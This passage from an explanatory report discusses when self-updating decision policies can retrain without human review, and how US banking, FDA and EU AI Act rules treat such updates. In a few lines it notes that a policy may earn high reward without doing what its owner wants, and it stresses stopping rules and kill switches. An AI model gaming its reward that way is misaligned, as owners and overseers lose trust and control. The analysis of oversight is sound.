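| Prices | Sometimes | Sales come quickly, lost customers show up later | Only within limits | For sales and price limits |
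| Credit | Rarely | It takes months and covers only approved applicants | No | Not until repayments arrive |
| Medical treatment | Rarely | Often late or incomplete | Often not | Only for narrow, well-understood choices |

The case for updating a policy without human review is strongest for news ordering, provided the site also tracks something besides clicks and excludes clearly harmful choices from the policy's options.

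It is less clear whether prices can be updated without human review. Azagirre and colleagues note that a temporary price rise during a shortage of drivers can make the service more reliable, but may also permanently lose price-sensitive riders to a competitor. A policy trained on immediate sales wouldn't learn about that loss. Updates without review are defensible if prices stay within a fixed range and a long-term holdout measures whether customers come back.

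For credit decisions, a person should approve each new version of the policy. The delay does almost no harm, the errors are serious, and a rejected applicant never gets a chance to show that the policy was wrong. The system can still retrain itself and prepare the evidence for the reviewer.

A poor update may be tolerable when the treatment is a message about toothbrushing, as in Oralytics, but not when it is a drug dose. Neither SmartChoices nor Feng's approval method is meant for decisions like drug dosing.

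### Reviewing the reward, the limits and the stopping rules

Even where nobody reviews individual updates, people still need to review whether the reward is the right one, how much freedom the policy should have, and when the updating should stop. An automatic test can't determine these things, though it can often determine whether today's version earns more reward than yesterday's.

At the news site, people might approve the following arrangement:

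- **Reward:** clicks on articles that readers finish.
- **Limits:** no violent stories for children, and at least 10% exploration.
- **Stopping rule:** suspend updates and show the editors' first choice if the champion's lead over that choice stays below half its usual size for a week.

The stopping rule should also suspend updates if nobody has confirmed the arrangement by a set date. Otherwise, updates will continue even if everyone forgets the review.

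The review date shouldn't depend on the calendar alone, because a policy that updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, goes through more than 400 versions in three months and has plenty of time to learn an unwanted habit. A sudden change in an independent measure, or any change to the service itself, should prompt an earlier review. Azagirre and colleagues expect to revise Lyft's algorithm regularly as the platform changes.

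This kind of review takes more skill than approving versions one by one, because reviewers have to imagine how a policy could earn a high reward without doing what the owner wants. But they may have only four reviews to do a year instead of 365, which leaves more time for each.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Official rules mostly follow the same division. They allow some automatic updates, but expect people to settle the terms beforehand and watch the results.

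| Rules | What they cover | Position on unattended updates |
|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance SR 26-2 | Statistical models, mainly at large banks | No specific ban or permission, but validation and monitoring should match the risk |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Devices that use AI software | Permitted if the regulator has authorised the plan and the updates follow it |
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" systems, including credit scoring and many medical devices | Possible without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance, with continuing human oversight |

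None of these is written for ordinary uses such as ranking news or setting shop prices, though general laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, still apply.

### US banks

Three US banking regulators issued joint guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

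Under SR 26-2, monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the model doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. How often the bank monitors a model depends on the model's type, its importance and the availability of new data.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it, which means testing how reliable it is and where it fails. How often they revalidate it depends partly on how much and how often it changes. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank would struggle to justify nightly updates this way, because they are routine.

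The regulators also want "effective challenge", which is criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. A promotion rule can't provide that by itself, but independent experts could challenge the rule and the records of what it has accepted.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, but it covers other AI and ordinary statistical models, so it would apply to a credit-scoring model that retrains on repayments. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

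In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the guidance to the banks it supervises. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

In November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) addressed part of what SR 26-2 had left out by introducing a framework for the agency's examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order had substituted it for "artificial intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

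According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes people who approve an action before it happens from those who monitor a system and can intervene in practice. The suitable arrangement depends on factors such as the consequences of the decisions, their volume and whether they can be reversed. Banks may also adapt their validation to models that update continuously. This leaves room for unattended updates in low-risk uses, but the framework creates no binding requirements and grants no formal permission.

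Voluntary guidance can still affect what banks do. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners now ask about AI governance and kill switches in routine examinations. A bank with a self-updating policy should expect examiners to ask who can stop it.

### US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest procedure for approving updates in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks a device maker to describe its planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The agency reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without submitting a new application each time.

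The National Law Review notes that such plans can cover changes that software makes automatically, also called continuous learning. Healthcare Dive reports that the maker must state which changes are automatic and whether every device will get the same ones. Each change must be specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new scans from the same types of scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. The plan could let software carry out every step. It wouldn't cover extending the program to look for tumours, because that would be outside the intended use.

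Because changes must be specific, it is hard to authorise a policy that can change in unforeseen ways. This problem is greater with generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. The paper does not change current requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (unless they are used to detect fraud), systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. Ordinary retail pricing and ranking news stories are not classed as high-risk.

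Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision or update. If the system keeps learning after release, Article 15 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops.

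Article 43 contains the provision closest to a change control plan. A substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The supplier of a lender's scoring system could specify monthly retraining on the same kinds of data, with stated limits on how far accuracy may vary. Using the score for a new purpose would fall outside that description.

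The provider of a credit score generally carries out this assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before any update. The European procedure therefore relies more on the provider's own judgement. Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device rules, which may require an outside body to examine a change.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime under a written plan. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data and check that each system still complies with the Act. An unattended system can gather most of these data automatically, but the provider remains responsible for acting on them.

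Under the Act as adopted, the requirements apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the dates in the current version of the Act before relying on the extra time.
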